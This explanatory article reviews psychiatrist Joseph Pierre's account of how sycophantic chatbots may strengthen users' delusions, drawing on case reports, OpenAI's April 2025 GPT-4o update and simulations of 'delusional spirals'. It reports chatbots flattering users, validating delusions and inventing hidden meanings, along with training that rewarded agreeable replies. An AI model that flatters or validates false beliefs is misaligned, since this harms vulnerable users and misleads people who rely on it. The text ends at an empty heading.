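# Joseph M. Pierre on chatbot sycophancy and delusions

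## What is AI-associated psychosis, and what does Pierre claim about it?

Joseph M. Pierre, a psychiatrist at the University of California, San Francisco, argues that chatbots such as ChatGPT can strengthen delusions because they tend to agree with their users and flatter them. He thinks the risk rises when a person uses a chatbot for hours on end and comes to treat it as a superhuman authority. He uses the term "AI-associated psychosis" to describe psychotic symptoms that doctors see alongside chatbot use, whatever the cause. It is not a formal diagnosis.

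Psychosis is a loss of contact with reality, which shows in delusions, hallucinations (seeing or hearing things that are not there) or disorganised thinking. A delusion is a fixed false belief that does not yield to contrary evidence. Someone who picks up a false fact from ChatGPT but drops it after checking an encyclopaedia does not have a delusion. In Yang and Young's PBS coverage of the subject in August 2025, Pierre gave the example of someone who thinks the CIA is after them, and added that the chatbot cases had mostly involved delusions. The word "hallucination" is confusing here because engineers also use it for false statements in a chatbot's output. *Psychosis in the Age of Large Language Models (LLMs)*, a review from June 2026, separates the engineers' sense from the clinical one.

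The chatbots run on large language models (LLMs), which are trained on huge amounts of text to predict what comes next. Developers then add a user interface and further training so that the system can mimic conversation, as López González explains in the UCSF article *Psychiatrists hope chat logs can reveal the secrets of AI psychosis*. In NewsNation's *People risking 'deification' using ChatGPT for emotional support*, Pierre described chatbots as built to produce responses that seem to make sense, as if a real person had written them. He also told PBS that they are not designed to be accurate. That last claim is a little too strong, since developers do work on accuracy, but a fluent answer can still be false, and readers cannot tell from the prose whether it is.

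Sycophancy is a chatbot's tendency to agree with or flatter the user at the expense of accuracy. It often takes the form of validation, a reply that treats the user's belief or feeling as justified. Validation can be helpful. For example, a bereaved person may well need to hear that their grief makes sense. But Pierre worries about what happens when a chatbot validates a delusion.

### Why "associated"

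Newspapers mostly use the term "AI psychosis", but Pierre and his UCSF colleagues avoid it because it suggests that the chatbot caused the illness, which nobody has established. Karthik Sarma, a psychiatry resident and computational health scientist who has published with Pierre, told López González that working out the cause is a "chicken and egg" problem. He described three possibilities. Heavy chatbot use might be a symptom rather than a cause, like the many showers one of his patients takes when becoming manic. The chatbot might trigger psychosis in someone who would never otherwise have had it, as lack of sleep and some drugs can. Or it might make an illness that was already going to happen start sooner or become more severe.

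Pierre uses two terms for psychosis to which chatbot use contributes. AI-exacerbated psychosis is an existing psychotic illness or tendency that chatbot use makes worse. AI-induced psychosis is psychosis that chatbot use causes in someone who had no significant mental illness. A doctor can use the umbrella term, AI-associated psychosis, without claiming that either has occurred.

*Chatbots, delusions, and treatment failure* (Palaniyappan and Krishnadas, 2026) describes a possible example of exacerbation. The patient, a 19-year-old man, believed that coded messages in online media were guiding him on a "mission", and he avoided drinking water in case it dissolved them. Clinicians diagnosed a first episode of psychosis and prescribed an antipsychotic. Six weeks later he had improved only a little, and he had gone from a few hours of gaming and social media to spending most evenings alone with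 an AI system. The illness came first. If the conversations made it worse, this is exacerbation. If he talked to the AI so much because he was ill and withdrawn, the case is like Sarma's shower example.

Press reports describe starker cases in less clinical detail. Aarhus University's *Professor sees urgent need for research on AI chatbots* recounts a Wall Street Journal story about a case that ended in death. Over long conversations with ChatGPT, which he called "Bobby", a 56-year-old man with a history of mental illness came to believe that people around him were conspiring against him. The chatbot's replies apparently confirmed this belief instead of challenging it.

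Pierre, Gaeta and colleagues (2025) published a case that illustrates induction. Ms. A, a 26-year-old woman with no history of psychosis, came to believe that she could talk to her dead brother through ChatGPT. Even she fits the definition only loosely, because she already had diagnoses of depression, anxiety and attention-deficit hyperactivity disorder. Much of the argument about AI-induced psychosis depends on whether a writer takes the term to require no previous psychosis or no significant mental illness.

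Pierre told PBS that he thought both kinds were happening, but that worsening was probably "much more common". He had seen a handful of patients, some with obvious and long-standing mental illness and a few without any substantial problems before they came to hospital. He judged cases in people with no earlier problems to be "fairly rare", because an enormous number of people use chatbots and the media had reported only a small number of cases.

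This was an informed guess, and it could be off in either direction. Journalists hear about the dramatic cases, and Pierre, who works mainly in a hospital, meets people only once they are very ill, so both would miss milder delusions. But Pierre and colleagues point out that some people whom the press described as having no psychiatric disorder may have had an undetected one, since no clinician had taken a careful history. They say a reporter could miss, for example, mild or undiagnosed psychotic and mood disorders, recent trauma, cannabis, prescription stimulants, a family history of psychosis and lack of sleep. So the total number of cases may be higher than the press count suggests, while the share that chatbots induced may be lower. Psychiatric News' *AI Psychosis More Common in Patients in Their First Episode* (2026) reports that the first large count from patient records found the phenomenon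 rare overall, which agrees with Pierre on the total.

Sarma has since sounded more doubtful that AI can induce psychosis. In UCSF Magazine's *Can AI Cause Psychosis?*, from autumn 2026, he said a chatbot was unlikely to trigger psychosis in someone without any risk factor or underlying vulnerability, though "we don't know for sure". This is compatible with what Pierre told PBS, because a person can be vulnerable for years without having a diagnosable illness. But it narrows the group of people whose psychosis could be called "AI-induced". People also use the label loosely. Pierre himself used "AI-induced psychosis" in a January 2026 interview, apparently to mean the phenomenon in general.

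### From the internet to the chatbot

Pierre's work on chatbots grew out of a long-standing interest in how people arrive at false beliefs. He is chief of the inpatient unit at UCSF's Langley Porter Psychiatric Hospital and, according to UCSF Health, has worked on clinical trials in schizophrenia and on early treatment for young people at high risk of psychosis. He studies what UCSF's *Joseph Pierre, MD* calls the "grey area" between psychopathology and normality, and much of that work concerns conspiracy theories. He also serves as an expert witness in court cases involving both psychosis and ideological belief.

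In 2016, Pierre argued that a person with a very odd belief a century ago could search a whole town without finding anyone who shared it, while a person online today can search the planet and will probably find others who do. He thought the validation they provide could make delusional thinking worse.

The book Pierre (2025), *False*, widened this to false belief in general. Its subtitle blames mistrust, disinformation and motivated reasoning, which is reasoning towards a conclusion one already wants. Pierre sees a continuum with full-blown delusions at one end and, further along, "delusion-like" beliefs of a religious, ideological or conspiratorial kind. That view shapes everything he later wrote about chatbots. If delusions were wholly unlike ordinary false beliefs, there would be little reason to expect that something as mild as agreement could help to produce one. On a continuum, a person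 can move along by degrees. The book also supplied a phrase, "confirmation bias on steroids", which Pierre and colleagues reused in 2025 for the effect a validating chatbot might have. (Confirmation bias is the habit of noticing whatever supports a belief and passing over the rest.)

Pierre began his argument about chatbots that summer with *Can AI Chatbots Worsen Psychosis and Cause Delusions?* (2025), a post on his Psychology Today blog. He opened by quoting his 2016 piece, then discussed the stories that Rolling Stone, Futurism and The New York Times had begun to publish. One person had learned from an AI "how to talk to God". Another said that ChatGPT had provided blueprints for a teleporter and access to an "ancient archive" about the builders of universes. In several accounts, the conversations began with innocent talk of mysticism or conspiracy theories and then escalated.

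The comparison with 2016 is a good one, but there is an important difference. On the internet, a believer still has to find other people who hold the belief, and those people have their own views and may dispute the details. A chatbot can generate agreement with a belief that only one person holds, in that person's own vocabulary and at any hour.

On 23 October 2025 Pierre published an opinion piece in the BMJ, *Can AI chatbots validate delusional thinking?* (2025). According to López González, it warns that chatbots, which companies design to be agreeable to boost engagement, may encourage delusions when they validate what users feel. Chatbots also make a lot of mistakes, and Pierre noted that this combination had led people to liken them to a Ouija board or a "psychic's con" more than to a source of truth. The Ouija board comparison is apt because the board's messages seem to come from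 outside, but the people touching the pointer are moving it. In their case report, Pierre and his co-authors cite the BMJ piece for the statement that it remains uncertain how far chatbots can induce delusions in people without existing mental illness.

### Østergaard's earlier warning

Both the blog post and the case report credit the hypothesis to Søren Dinesen Østergaard, a Danish psychiatrist at Aarhus University, who proposed it in an editorial in Schizophrenia Bulletin in August 2023, less than a year after ChatGPT's release. Østergaard had been trying out chatbots and had a gut feeling that they could be risky for people prone to delusions.

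Østergaard reasoned that chatbot exchanges are so lifelike that a user easily gets the impression of a real person at the other end while knowing there is none. He thought the strain of holding both ideas, which psychologists call cognitive dissonance, might fuel delusions in people already prone to psychosis. He added that hardly anyone understands how the systems work inside, which leaves plenty of room for paranoid explanations. Dolan (2025), in *ChatGPT psychosis?*, describes scenarios that Østergaard made up, when there were no verified cases, to show what clinicians might meet. One patient believes that a foreign intelligence agency is spying through the chatbot, and another believes they have worked out with ChatGPT how to save the planet's climate.

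Then users, relatives and journalists began writing to Østergaard about long chatbot sessions in which an unusual idea had hardened into a conviction. Dolan reports that monthly views of his 2023 editorial rose from about 100 to more than 1,300 between May and June 2025, as press coverage grew and soon after an update to OpenAI's GPT-4o model that critics had found overly sycophantic. In *Chatbots and delusions* (2025), Østergaard concedes that the 2023 concern was "merely based on speculation" and names sycophancy as the likely cause. He told Aarhus University that he was personally "quite certain" of a causal link, but that his opinion was uninteresting until someone had tested it.

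Pierre and Østergaard agree about sycophancy, then, and Pierre's additions are mostly clinical. Østergaard had asked for case reports by professionals to replace press anecdotes, and Pierre's group supplied one of the first, with the patient's chat logs alongside her medical history. Pierre also separated cases where chatbot use exacerbated psychosis from cases where it induced it, whereas the 2023 editorial had concerned people prone to psychosis. He shifted some of the attention to the user with two warning signs, which he calls immersion (spending hours with the chatbot) and deification (seeing it as a superhuman authority). His last addition comes from *False* and applies well beyond psychiatry.

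### The canary in the coal mine

In the BMJ piece, Pierre called AI-associated psychosis a "canary in the coal mine", meaning that the patients are an early sign of a harm that will reach everyone else. He expects chatbots to encourage "more mundane false beliefs" too, including conspiracy theories, science denialism, political propaganda and "alternative facts". He has since said that the use of AI for information warfare will likely pose a much greater risk than AI-associated psychosis.

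Pierre expanded on his argument in an interview with the psychiatrist Allen Frances for Psychiatric Times, *Chatbot-Generated Propaganda Threatens Democracy* (Frances, 2026). He believes that users "tend to accept as gospel whatever chatbots say", and that deification works the same way in the general public as in his patients. He cited a Pew poll in which most people who searched on Google took the AI summary and did not click through to the sources. A propagandist who once needed a building full of paid trolls can now generate messages cheaply, tailor them to each reader's personal data, or train a chatbot to be biased. Repetition also helps, because people find a claim more credible the more often they encounter it, even when they know it is false.

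This argument has a gap. Sycophancy explains the clinical cases, where the chatbot agrees with a belief the user brings. It doesn't help much to explain propaganda, where somebody else supplies the belief and the user may have started out with the opposite one, because a chatbot that agrees with everyone will also agree with the sceptic. Misplaced trust in the machine could link a patient who thinks ChatGPT is a god to a voter who believes a fake statistic, so the canary claim depends almost entirely on deification. The Pew result is weak evidence for that because it measured clicking, and people skip the sources for many reasons, including not caring much about the answer.

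Pierre is aware that he might be overstating the danger. He told Frances that new technologies tend to set off moral panics and that he did not want to be a "Chicken Little". He also thinks AI could do a great deal of good. But he was "not particularly hopeful", given that the White House was calling for deregulation of the AI industry and the State Department office that countered foreign propaganda had closed.

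## How could an agreeable chatbot strengthen a delusion?

Chatbots pick up much of their agreeableness late in training. Once a model has learned to predict text, developers show it examples of good replies and then use reinforcement learning, in which the model produces replies to a prompt, the developers' system scores them, and training makes high-scoring replies more likely. Part of the score usually reflects what people like. Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians*, point out that users often give positive feedback to replies they find agreeable. For example, if people who ask about weak business plans approve of praise more than criticism, training moves the model towards praise, even if nobody at the company intended it.

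### The April 2025 update

OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, one of the models behind ChatGPT, on 24 and 25 April 2025. In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, published on 29 April, the company said that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and that the model's replies had become "overly supportive but disingenuous".

A second post, OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), explains in more detail how the update made the model sycophantic. The update combined several changes, including changes to how feedback and memory were used, and each had looked good on its own. One added a reward signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. OpenAI believes that together the changes weakened its main reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check". The updated model flattered people and also validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them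 to act impulsively.

OpenAI had tested the update before release, but mostly in ways that could not have caught the problem. Automated tests of skills and behaviour generally looked good, and the safety tests concentrated on direct harm by malicious users. In A/B tests, a small group of users tried the new version and seemed to like it, as one would expect if its fault was pleasing them too much. Some expert testers said the model "felt" slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific pre-release test for sycophancy. The company released the update because of the users' positive response and later said that this was "the wrong call". By Sunday 27 April, it had recognised the problem. It changed the model's standing instructions that night and on Monday started restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

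Pierre treats sycophancy as a general trait of chatbots and does not mention this update in the case report or the PBS interview. Østergaard, by contrast, sees 25 April as a turning point. According to The Decoder's *Psychiatrist warns of AI-driven delusions as OpenAI's Sam Altman admits risks*, he linked the update to a sharp rise in reports of delusions.

The update can't be the whole explanation, because it was live for only days and the cases stretch over months. *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025) reports that the company's leaders were already getting puzzling emails about extraordinary ChatGPT conversations in March. The update also can't explain cases involving other companies' products, such as Grok. The Pulitzer Center's *AI Psychosis* (2026) describes Jim, a 51-year-old sign-maker from the west of England who was using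 Grok and became convinced that spring that it was alive.

The few days before the rollback may still have triggered delusions in some people, and those delusions could have outlasted it. But a longer-lasting cause fits the dates better. OpenAI had optimised ChatGPT to make people use it more, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's drive to make ChatGPT more agreeable left it validating user delusions*, a summary of the same New York Times investigation. The reporters identified nearly 50 people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT. Nine went to hospital and three died.

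The update is better evidence for the narrower point that a change in training made a chatbot noticeably more sycophantic in a single release, and that the users who tried it liked the result.

### From agreement to conviction

In Pierre's account, a chatbot's validation does harm partly by sparing users the disagreement they would meet from other people. A person who tells a friend that the neighbours are sending coded messages will probably get a frown or an argument. Pierre, Gaeta and colleagues (2025) argue in *You're Not Crazy* that some users may come to prefer a chatbot that seems human and rarely disagrees over people who would challenge them. The chatbot also supplies support for the belief on request, which they call "confirmation bias on steroids". They think this could impair reality testing, the ability to check one's ideas against the world, when the conversation turns to metaphysics.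 That seems plausible, since few everyday facts can contradict a claim about the spirit world.

Pierre and his colleagues also compare chatbots with television and radio. People with psychosis have long believed that these were sending them personal messages, but the broadcasts were the same for everyone. In Ms. A's chat logs, by contrast, the researchers found that the chatbot's replies had helped form her delusions.

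A chatbot can add details to a belief as well as endorse it. Augustin, Pollak and Morrin (2026), in *Characterizing the spiral*, recount a press report about a man who asked ChatGPT to check a Chinese food receipt for hidden messages. The reply praised his "great eye" and listed supposed references to his mother, an ex-girlfriend, intelligence agencies and a demonic sigil. Augustin and colleagues call this "hyperpersonalized generation". They hypothesize that it combines with sycophancy, and with chatbots' tendency to copy a user's way of writing, to produce an "amplification spiral".

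Some evidence suggests that flattery shifts opinions, though a stronger opinion is still very different from a fixed false belief. *Substance-induced manic psychosis in which delusions were corroborated by a chatbot*, another case report, cites research in which sycophantic chatbots made people's attitudes more extreme, increased their overconfidence and encouraged them to depend on the chatbot.

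The effect of a chatbot's agreement grows with the time a user spends talking to it. Pierre told Yang and Young that he saw "a kind of dose effect", with long sessions often crowding out human company, sleep "or even eating". Unlike a friend, who eventually gets tired or irritated and goes home, a chatbot keeps replying for as long as the user keeps typing. Augustin and colleagues mention a 47-year-old man with no previous mental illness who spent more than 300 hours in conversation with one. OpenAI told PBS that its safeguards work best in short exchanges and can become less reliable in long ones.

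Long sessions also do harm by displacing sleep and social contact. Sleep loss and social withdrawal are both risk factors for psychosis, and *A scoping review on the mental health harms of LLM-based chatbots* discusses them in terms of the diathesis-stress model, in which illness appears when someone already vulnerable is under enough stress. This risk hardly depends on what the chatbot says, so a vulnerable person who stayed up for three nights talking to a perfectly candid chatbot would still be at risk.

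"Dose effect" is a strong term for what Pierre has observed, though. Researchers establish a drug's dose effect by comparing people on different doses. Pierre has no such comparison, because heavy users who stay well don't come to hospital. Heavy use may also be a symptom rather than a cause, as in Sarma's shower example, or it may be both. *Artificial intelligence (AI) psychosis* suggests that vulnerability may lead to intensive use, which then makes the illness worse.

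A user who deifies a chatbot thinks it knows more than any person could, and so gives each reply more weight. This helps to explain why people might believe a chatbot over their own family. Deification is easy to confuse with the ELIZA effect, the tendency to treat a text program as a person, which is named after a 1960s program that imitated a psychotherapist. The ELIZA effect helps to explain why people might prefer a chatbot's company. They may grow fond of it and feel that it understands them, while still accepting that it gets things wrong.

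The research that Pierre and colleagues cite supports this distinction. *The influence of mental state attributions on trust in large language models* (Colombatto, Birch and Fleming, 2025) found that people's trust depended on how intelligent they thought the model was, rather than how human. *What large language models know and what people think they know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2025) found that users tend to overestimate the accuracy of a model's answers. *Lower artificial intelligence literacy predicts greater AI receptivity* (Tully, Longoni and Appel, 2025) found that people who know less about AI are more inclined to use it, as are people who see it as magical and are awed by what it can do.

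Pierre and colleagues infer from these studies that deification might be a risk factor, but none of the three studies was about delusions. If overestimating chatbots is common, it can't be enough to cause psychosis, because very few people who do it become psychotic. The finding about AI literacy also doesn't fit Ms. A well, because she had worked with language models and understood them well. *AI Literacy Is a Deflection of Responsibility*, a letter replying to the case report, attributes deification to the companies, which have an incentive to present their products as superhuman.

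### A worked illustration

Some simple arithmetic shows how validation, immersion and deification could combine. The numbers are only an illustration, and nobody has measured them in patients.

Suppose a man thinks there is a 10% chance that a former employer is spying on him through his phone. In odds, that is 1 to 9. He mentions it to a chatbot, which agrees. Bayes' rule, the standard rule for revising a belief in the light of evidence, works like this:

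new odds = old odds × (chance of this reply if the belief is true ÷ chance of this reply if it is false)

If a user thinks the chatbot is twice as likely to agree with a true belief as with a false one, each agreeing reply doubles the odds he gives the belief. Five replies raise those odds from 1:9 (10%) to 32:9 (about 78%), and ten raise them to about 99%. A warier user might multiply the odds by only 1.2 each time.

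| Agreeing replies | Odds double each time | Odds rise by a factor of 1.2 | Replies carry no evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| 5 | 78% | 22% | 10% |
| 10 | 99% | 41% | 10% |
| 20 | over 99.9% | 81% | 10% |

Deification raises the multiplier, and immersion raises the number of replies. Wariness helps a lot at first, but even with a multiplier of 1.2, 38 agreeing replies are enough to raise the belief from 10% to 99%, and someone who talks to a chatbot all night could easily get that many. A sceptical friend can lower the odds, so it matters a good deal whether the man is still talking to his friends. If each of the friend's objections halved the odds, five would cancel five doublings and bring the belief back to 10%.

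All this assumes that the chatbot's agreement is evidence. If it would agree whether or not the belief were true, the two chances in the formula are equal, the multiplier is 1, and the belief should stay at 10% after any number of replies. In that case, the man's basic mistake is misjudging when the chatbot agrees. He may also be double counting, since asking one source the same question ten times gives him something closer to one opinion than to ten.

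### A model of an ideal reasoner

Chandra and colleagues built a computer model to test whether careful reasoning protects a chatbot user, and found that even someone who applies Bayes' rule perfectly can form badly mistaken beliefs.

The simulated user wants to know whether a statement is true, such as that vaccines are safe. In the model it is true, but she starts out only 50% sure. In each round she voices an opinion at random, based on her current belief, so if she is 70% sure of the statement, she affirms it 70% of the time. The bot then draws two facts, each with a 3/5 chance of favouring the statement if the statement is true and a 2/5 chance if it is false. The bot reports one of these facts, which it may falsify, and she revises her belief.

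In an impartial reply, the bot reports one of the two facts at random, while in a sycophantic reply it reports whatever best supports the opinion the user has just voiced, true or not. It isn't trying to convince her of anything in particular. Chandra and colleagues varied the share of sycophantic replies from 0 to 100% in steps of ten percentage points and ran 10,000 conversations of 100 rounds at each level. They counted a "catastrophic delusional spiral" whenever the user became at least 99% sure of the falsehood.

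In the first version, she assumes that the bot is impartial. Each reply multiplies her odds by 1.5, up or down, and she becomes more than 99% confident in the false claim once she has had twelve more replies against the truth than for it. With an impartial bot this almost never happens, because most of the facts support the truth. With a bot that is always sycophantic it happens in about half of the conversations, because her first opinion is equally likely to be right or wrong and the replies tend to reinforce it. Even with 10% sycophancy, it was significantly more common than with an impartial bot. As a rough guide to real chatbots, Chandra and colleagues cite Fanous, Goldberg and colleagues (2025), who in *SycEval* measured sycophancy rates of 50% to 70% across leading models of the time.

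False claims alone could also mislead people, so the researchers ran another bot that made up claims at random. It caused some spirals, but fewer than the sycophantic bot at every level. Its errors did not follow the user's opinions and so did not reinforce them.

Next they limited the sycophantic bot to true facts, but it could still choose which ones to report. When the user voices the false opinion, at least one of the two facts will support it 64% of the time, whereas an impartial bot would report a supporting fact only 40% of the time. So even when the evidence favours the truth, a fully sycophantic bot can give replies that mostly favour the error without saying anything false. Spirals were rarer than before but still rose with sycophancy, and the increase was already significant at 10% sycophancy. A chatbot that cites real sources could mislead someone in the same way.

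The researchers then tried warning the user. She knew that the bot might be sycophantic, but not how often, so she had to estimate that while judging the statement. Spirals became much rarer, but when 10% to 50% of replies were sycophantic, they were still significantly more common than with an impartial bot. From 60% upwards the rate fell, because she could detect that much flattery and discount it. A moderately sycophantic bot is harder to handle because some of its replies are honest and she can't tell which.

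With both measures in place, spirals were still less common than for a user without the warning, but they became more common than with an impartial chatbot once 20% of replies were sycophantic. The truthful sycophant misled the informed user more than the one that made things up. Chandra and colleagues suspect that selective truth leaves fewer signs for her to detect.

According to Chandra and colleagues, two real users also kept spiralling after they came to suspect that their chatbots were sycophantic. Eugene Torres, an accountant, came to believe that he was trapped in a false universe, and Allan Brooks believed that he had made a fundamental mathematical discovery. In other studies that Chandra's team reviews, some people who noticed sycophancy became more sceptical, while others accepted it or even liked it.

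The model shows that Pierre's mechanism is coherent, and it counts against the idea that only careless thinkers are at risk. We can conclude much less from it about patients. In the model, a delusion is just 99% confidence in something false, and the simulated user always responds to evidence. A long enough run of impartial facts would therefore correct her belief, but it would not correct a clinical delusion.

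The simulation also leaves out most of what Pierre means by immersion. The simulated user doesn't lose sleep, and she has no friends to withdraw from because the bot is her only source of information. Her starting point of 50% is reasonable for someone unsure about vaccines, but few people would start there on whether they can talk to the dead. Chandra and colleagues found that a higher initial belief in the truth made spirals rarer overall, although the pattern across conditions stayed the same. They point out that small increases matter when a billion people use chatbots. But they chose their settings arbitrarily, so their rates don't predict how many people will become ill.

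They describe the ideal reasoner as an upper limit on how well humans could resist a sycophantic chatbot. That seems right only for people who treat the chatbot's replies as evidence. A stubborn person who ignores its replies may reason poorly, but the chatbot won't persuade them of anything.

*Technological folie à deux* (Dohnány, Kurth-Nelson and colleagues, 2026) comes a little closer to describing illness. Its title borrows the psychiatric term for a delusion that one person passes to another, and in its simulation the user's paranoia and the chatbot's sycophancy reinforce each other. But equations determine the simulated user's beliefs, so researchers have to read real conversations to find out whether patients' beliefs grow in this way. Those conversations have since suggested other possible mechanisms as well.

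## What does Pierre's published case show about cause and prevention?

The patient whom Pierre and colleagues call Ms. A was a medical professional. Each day she took 150 mg of venlafaxine, an antidepressant, and 40 mg of methylphenidate, a stimulant for her attention-deficit hyperactivity disorder. Her mother had generalised anxiety disorder and her maternal grandfather had obsessive-compulsive disorder, but she had never had mania or psychosis. She had learned how language models work at school and in her job, though she had never used a chatbot.

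She started using GPT-4o after an on-call shift that left her with a "36-hour sleep deficit". Some of her questions were mundane, but others were about her brother, a software engineer who had died three years earlier, and whether he had left behind an AI version of himself that she was "supposed to find". She spent another sleepless night with the chatbot, giving it more and more details about him so that it could "unlock" information. Live Science's *Diagnostic dilemma* quotes a prompt in which she asked for help talking to him again and told ChatGPT to use "magical realism energy".

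ChatGPT warned that it could never replace her brother and that a "full consciousness download" was impossible. But it also listed his "digital footprints" from his earlier life online. It said "digital resurrection tools" were "emerging in real life", so she could build an AI that talked to her in a "real-feeling" way. As she became more convinced, it reassured her, "You're not crazy. You're not stuck. You're at the edge of something."

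The claim about resurrection tools was roughly true, since "griefbots" that imitate the dead already exist. As in Chandra's simulations, true statements can still push someone towards a false belief. The warnings were also accurate, but they didn't stop her.

Several hours later she was in a psychiatric hospital, agitated and disorganised, talking fast and jumping from one idea to the next. She believed that ChatGPT was testing her and that she could communicate with her brother. Her doctors tried three antipsychotics, tapered the venlafaxine and withheld the methylphenidate. On the third antipsychotic, cariprazine, with a bedtime sedative as needed, her delusions went away completely. She went home after seven days with a diagnosis of "unspecified psychosis" and a note to "rule out" bipolar disorder, meaning that her doctors considered it possible but unconfirmed.

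### The relapse

Ms. A's outpatient psychiatrist then stopped the cariprazine and restarted the venlafaxine and methylphenidate. She went back to ChatGPT, named it "Alfred" after Batman's butler, and told it to give her therapy. She also talked to it at length about a developing relationship, "to see if the boy liked me". Her account had switched automatically to GPT-5, which she found "much harder to manipulate".

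Three months after the first episode, she lost sleep while travelling by air. The delusion about her brother returned, and she also began to believe that ChatGPT was "phishing" her and taking over her phone. She went back to hospital, took cariprazine again and had no persistent delusions when she left three days later.

| | First episode | Second episode |
|---|---|---|
| Model | GPT-4o | GPT-5 |
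| Lost sleep | On-call shift, then a night with the chatbot | Air travel |
| Stimulant and antidepressant | Taking both | Taking both again |
| Antipsychotic beforehand | None | Stopped after discharge |
| Chatbot's encouragement of the delusion | Extensive | Little |
| Hospital stay | 7 days | 3 days |

### What caused the psychosis?

The best evidence that the chatbot contributed is the timing. Pierre told Live Science that the idea arose only during the night of immersive use and that "there was no precursor". The team had the chat logs, so they did not have to rely on Ms. A's memory of how the belief developed.

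But Ms. A raised the question herself, and the words "supposed to find" already hint at a message meant for her. Her psychosis may have been starting as she typed them. Paul Appelbaum, a psychiatrist at Columbia University who was not involved in the case, told Live Science that it can be hard to tell whether a chatbot triggered an episode or amplified one that was already emerging.

Her psychosis also has several other possible explanations, which Pierre and colleagues acknowledge. She had lost a lot of sleep, was taking a stimulant, had a mood disorder and described a long-standing tendency to "magical thinking". They think her admissions fit either brief psychotic disorder or a manic psychosis fuelled by lack of sleep and increased activity. Fast speech and racing ideas are typical of mania, and antidepressants can trigger mania in people with bipolar disorder, so the venlafaxine may also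 have contributed.

We can't tell from her recovery which of these mattered, because the hospital changed so much at once. It gave her antipsychotics, withheld the stimulant, tapered the antidepressant and helped her sleep. It presumably also interrupted her conversations with ChatGPT.

The relapse makes the chatbot's encouragement look less important. Pierre and his co-authors say the second set of delusions arose "largely without encouragement from ChatGPT", and they accept that this supports seeing the chatbot's role as "more coincidental than causal". They don't explain how they judged the later conversations, and the log review they describe covers the period before the first admission.

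Still, the relapse doesn't rule out a role for GPT-4o. A delusion can return once it has formed, and Ms. A was no longer taking an antipsychotic. GPT-4o's replies could have helped create the belief, and lost sleep could have revived it three months later. If she had previously worked similar on-call shifts while taking the same medicines without becoming psychotic, the chatbot would be a more likely cause, but the case report doesn't include this information.

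The April 2025 update is probably not to blame. Ms. A relapsed after switching to GPT-5, which OpenAI released on 7 August, so her first admission was probably in May or later, after OpenAI had withdrawn the update. But the version OpenAI restored was sycophantic too. According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, it was one of the versions Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had called "too sycophant-y and annoying".

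Any of the three relationships that Sarma described to López González (symptom, trigger or aggravation) could explain the case. Aggravation seems to fit best, because Ms. A was exhausted, grieving and taking a stimulant when she began to entertain a strange idea, and the chatbot's replies added detail to the idea and reassured her. But this is a judgement about plausibility, and the logs would look much the same if the chatbot had triggered her delusions.

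The case is consistent with Sarma's later doubts about people with no vulnerability, because Ms. A had several vulnerabilities. MedPage Today's article about the case lists a relationship with OpenAI among Sarma's disclosures, without giving details.

Pierre told MedPage Today that the case showed psychosis "can arise in the setting of chatbot use" in people with no previous history of it. Doctors use "in the setting of" for things that occur together, whether or not one causes the other. The case supports Pierre's claim, but it can't show that ChatGPT was necessary for the patient's psychosis.

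### Pierre's advice

Pierre advises people to avoid immersion and deification. Pierre and colleagues suggest doing so by restoring sleep, taking "digital detoxes" and learning more about AI. López González reports that Pierre and Sarma also want doctors to ask about chatbot use and patients to bring it up. Sarma knows that some patients fear judgement, but he thinks openness is safest.

Pierre and his co-authors present these measures as ideas for researchers to test. They also ask whether medication is always necessary, since some patients might recover with sleep and a break from the chatbot. Ms. A took antipsychotics both times, so her case can't show whether she would have recovered without them.

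Of the three measures, her case best supports protecting sleep. Both episodes followed lost sleep, and sleep would have been worth restoring even if the chatbot had done no harm. Someone who has to stay up all night on call can still wait to use ChatGPT until they have slept.

The argument for a break is weaker but still reasonable. Ms. A now plans to use ChatGPT only for work, which would rule out using it as a therapist or to look for her brother. She may find that limit hard to keep, since her first use of GPT-4o mixed everyday questions with the search for him.

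Sarma told UCSF Magazine that his group is also developing a questionnaire to spot problematic chatbot use. Some questions are adapted from screening for gambling disorder, such as whether the person is honest with others about their use and whether they have tried and failed to stop. The researchers added questions about whether the person can no longer complete tasks without a chatbot, prefers its company to that of family or friends, or believes it over human experts. Sarma says none of these is necessarily a problem alone, but a combination may be.

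Asking about patterns can reveal problems that individual replies do not. Sarma describes a colleague's patient who worries about her health and asks ChatGPT about the same ache 20 times a day. Each answer is suitably reassuring, but the repetition could be making her anxiety worse.

### Jutla's objection

Amandeep Jutla, a neuropsychiatrist at Columbia, objected in a letter to the journal that advice about AI literacy shifts responsibility from companies to users. He argued that deification is "not a misunderstanding" but the predictable result of how companies design and market chatbots.

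On design, he pointed out that companies chose a text interface although researchers had known about the ELIZA effect for decades, and that the effect influences even people who know better. On marketing, he cited the term "AI", which recalls science fiction, as well as mystical-looking logos and executives' claims. Altman, for example, had compared talking to ChatGPT with talking to "a legitimate PhD-level expert in anything". A user who treats the product as an oracle keeps using it and pays for a subscription. Jutla compared this with gambling, saying that the industry had steered policy and research towards problem gamblers and away from its own practices.

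Jutla considered the executives' claims exaggerated, but his argument doesn't depend on that. A model could be very good at mathematics and still be terrible at judging whether a dead man has left his sister a message. People who hear about its mathematical ability may wrongly trust it about the message too.

Jutla also pointed to Ms. A's expertise. If it didn't protect her, it's hard to see why teaching other people what she knew would be enough.

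One possible answer is that she knew that language models predict text but not that companies train chatbots in ways that reward agreeable replies. Learning about sycophancy might have helped her more, though in Chandra's simulations knowing about it did not fully protect users. Such knowledge may also be hard to use after a night or two without sleep, especially if mania is beginning.

The case is weaker evidence for Jutla's claim about marketing, because it's unclear how far Ms. A deified ChatGPT at all. Her belief that it was testing her suggests she saw it as having some authority. But she later named it after a butler and complained that the new version was harder to manipulate, which fits poorly with seeing it as a god.

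### Pierre's reply

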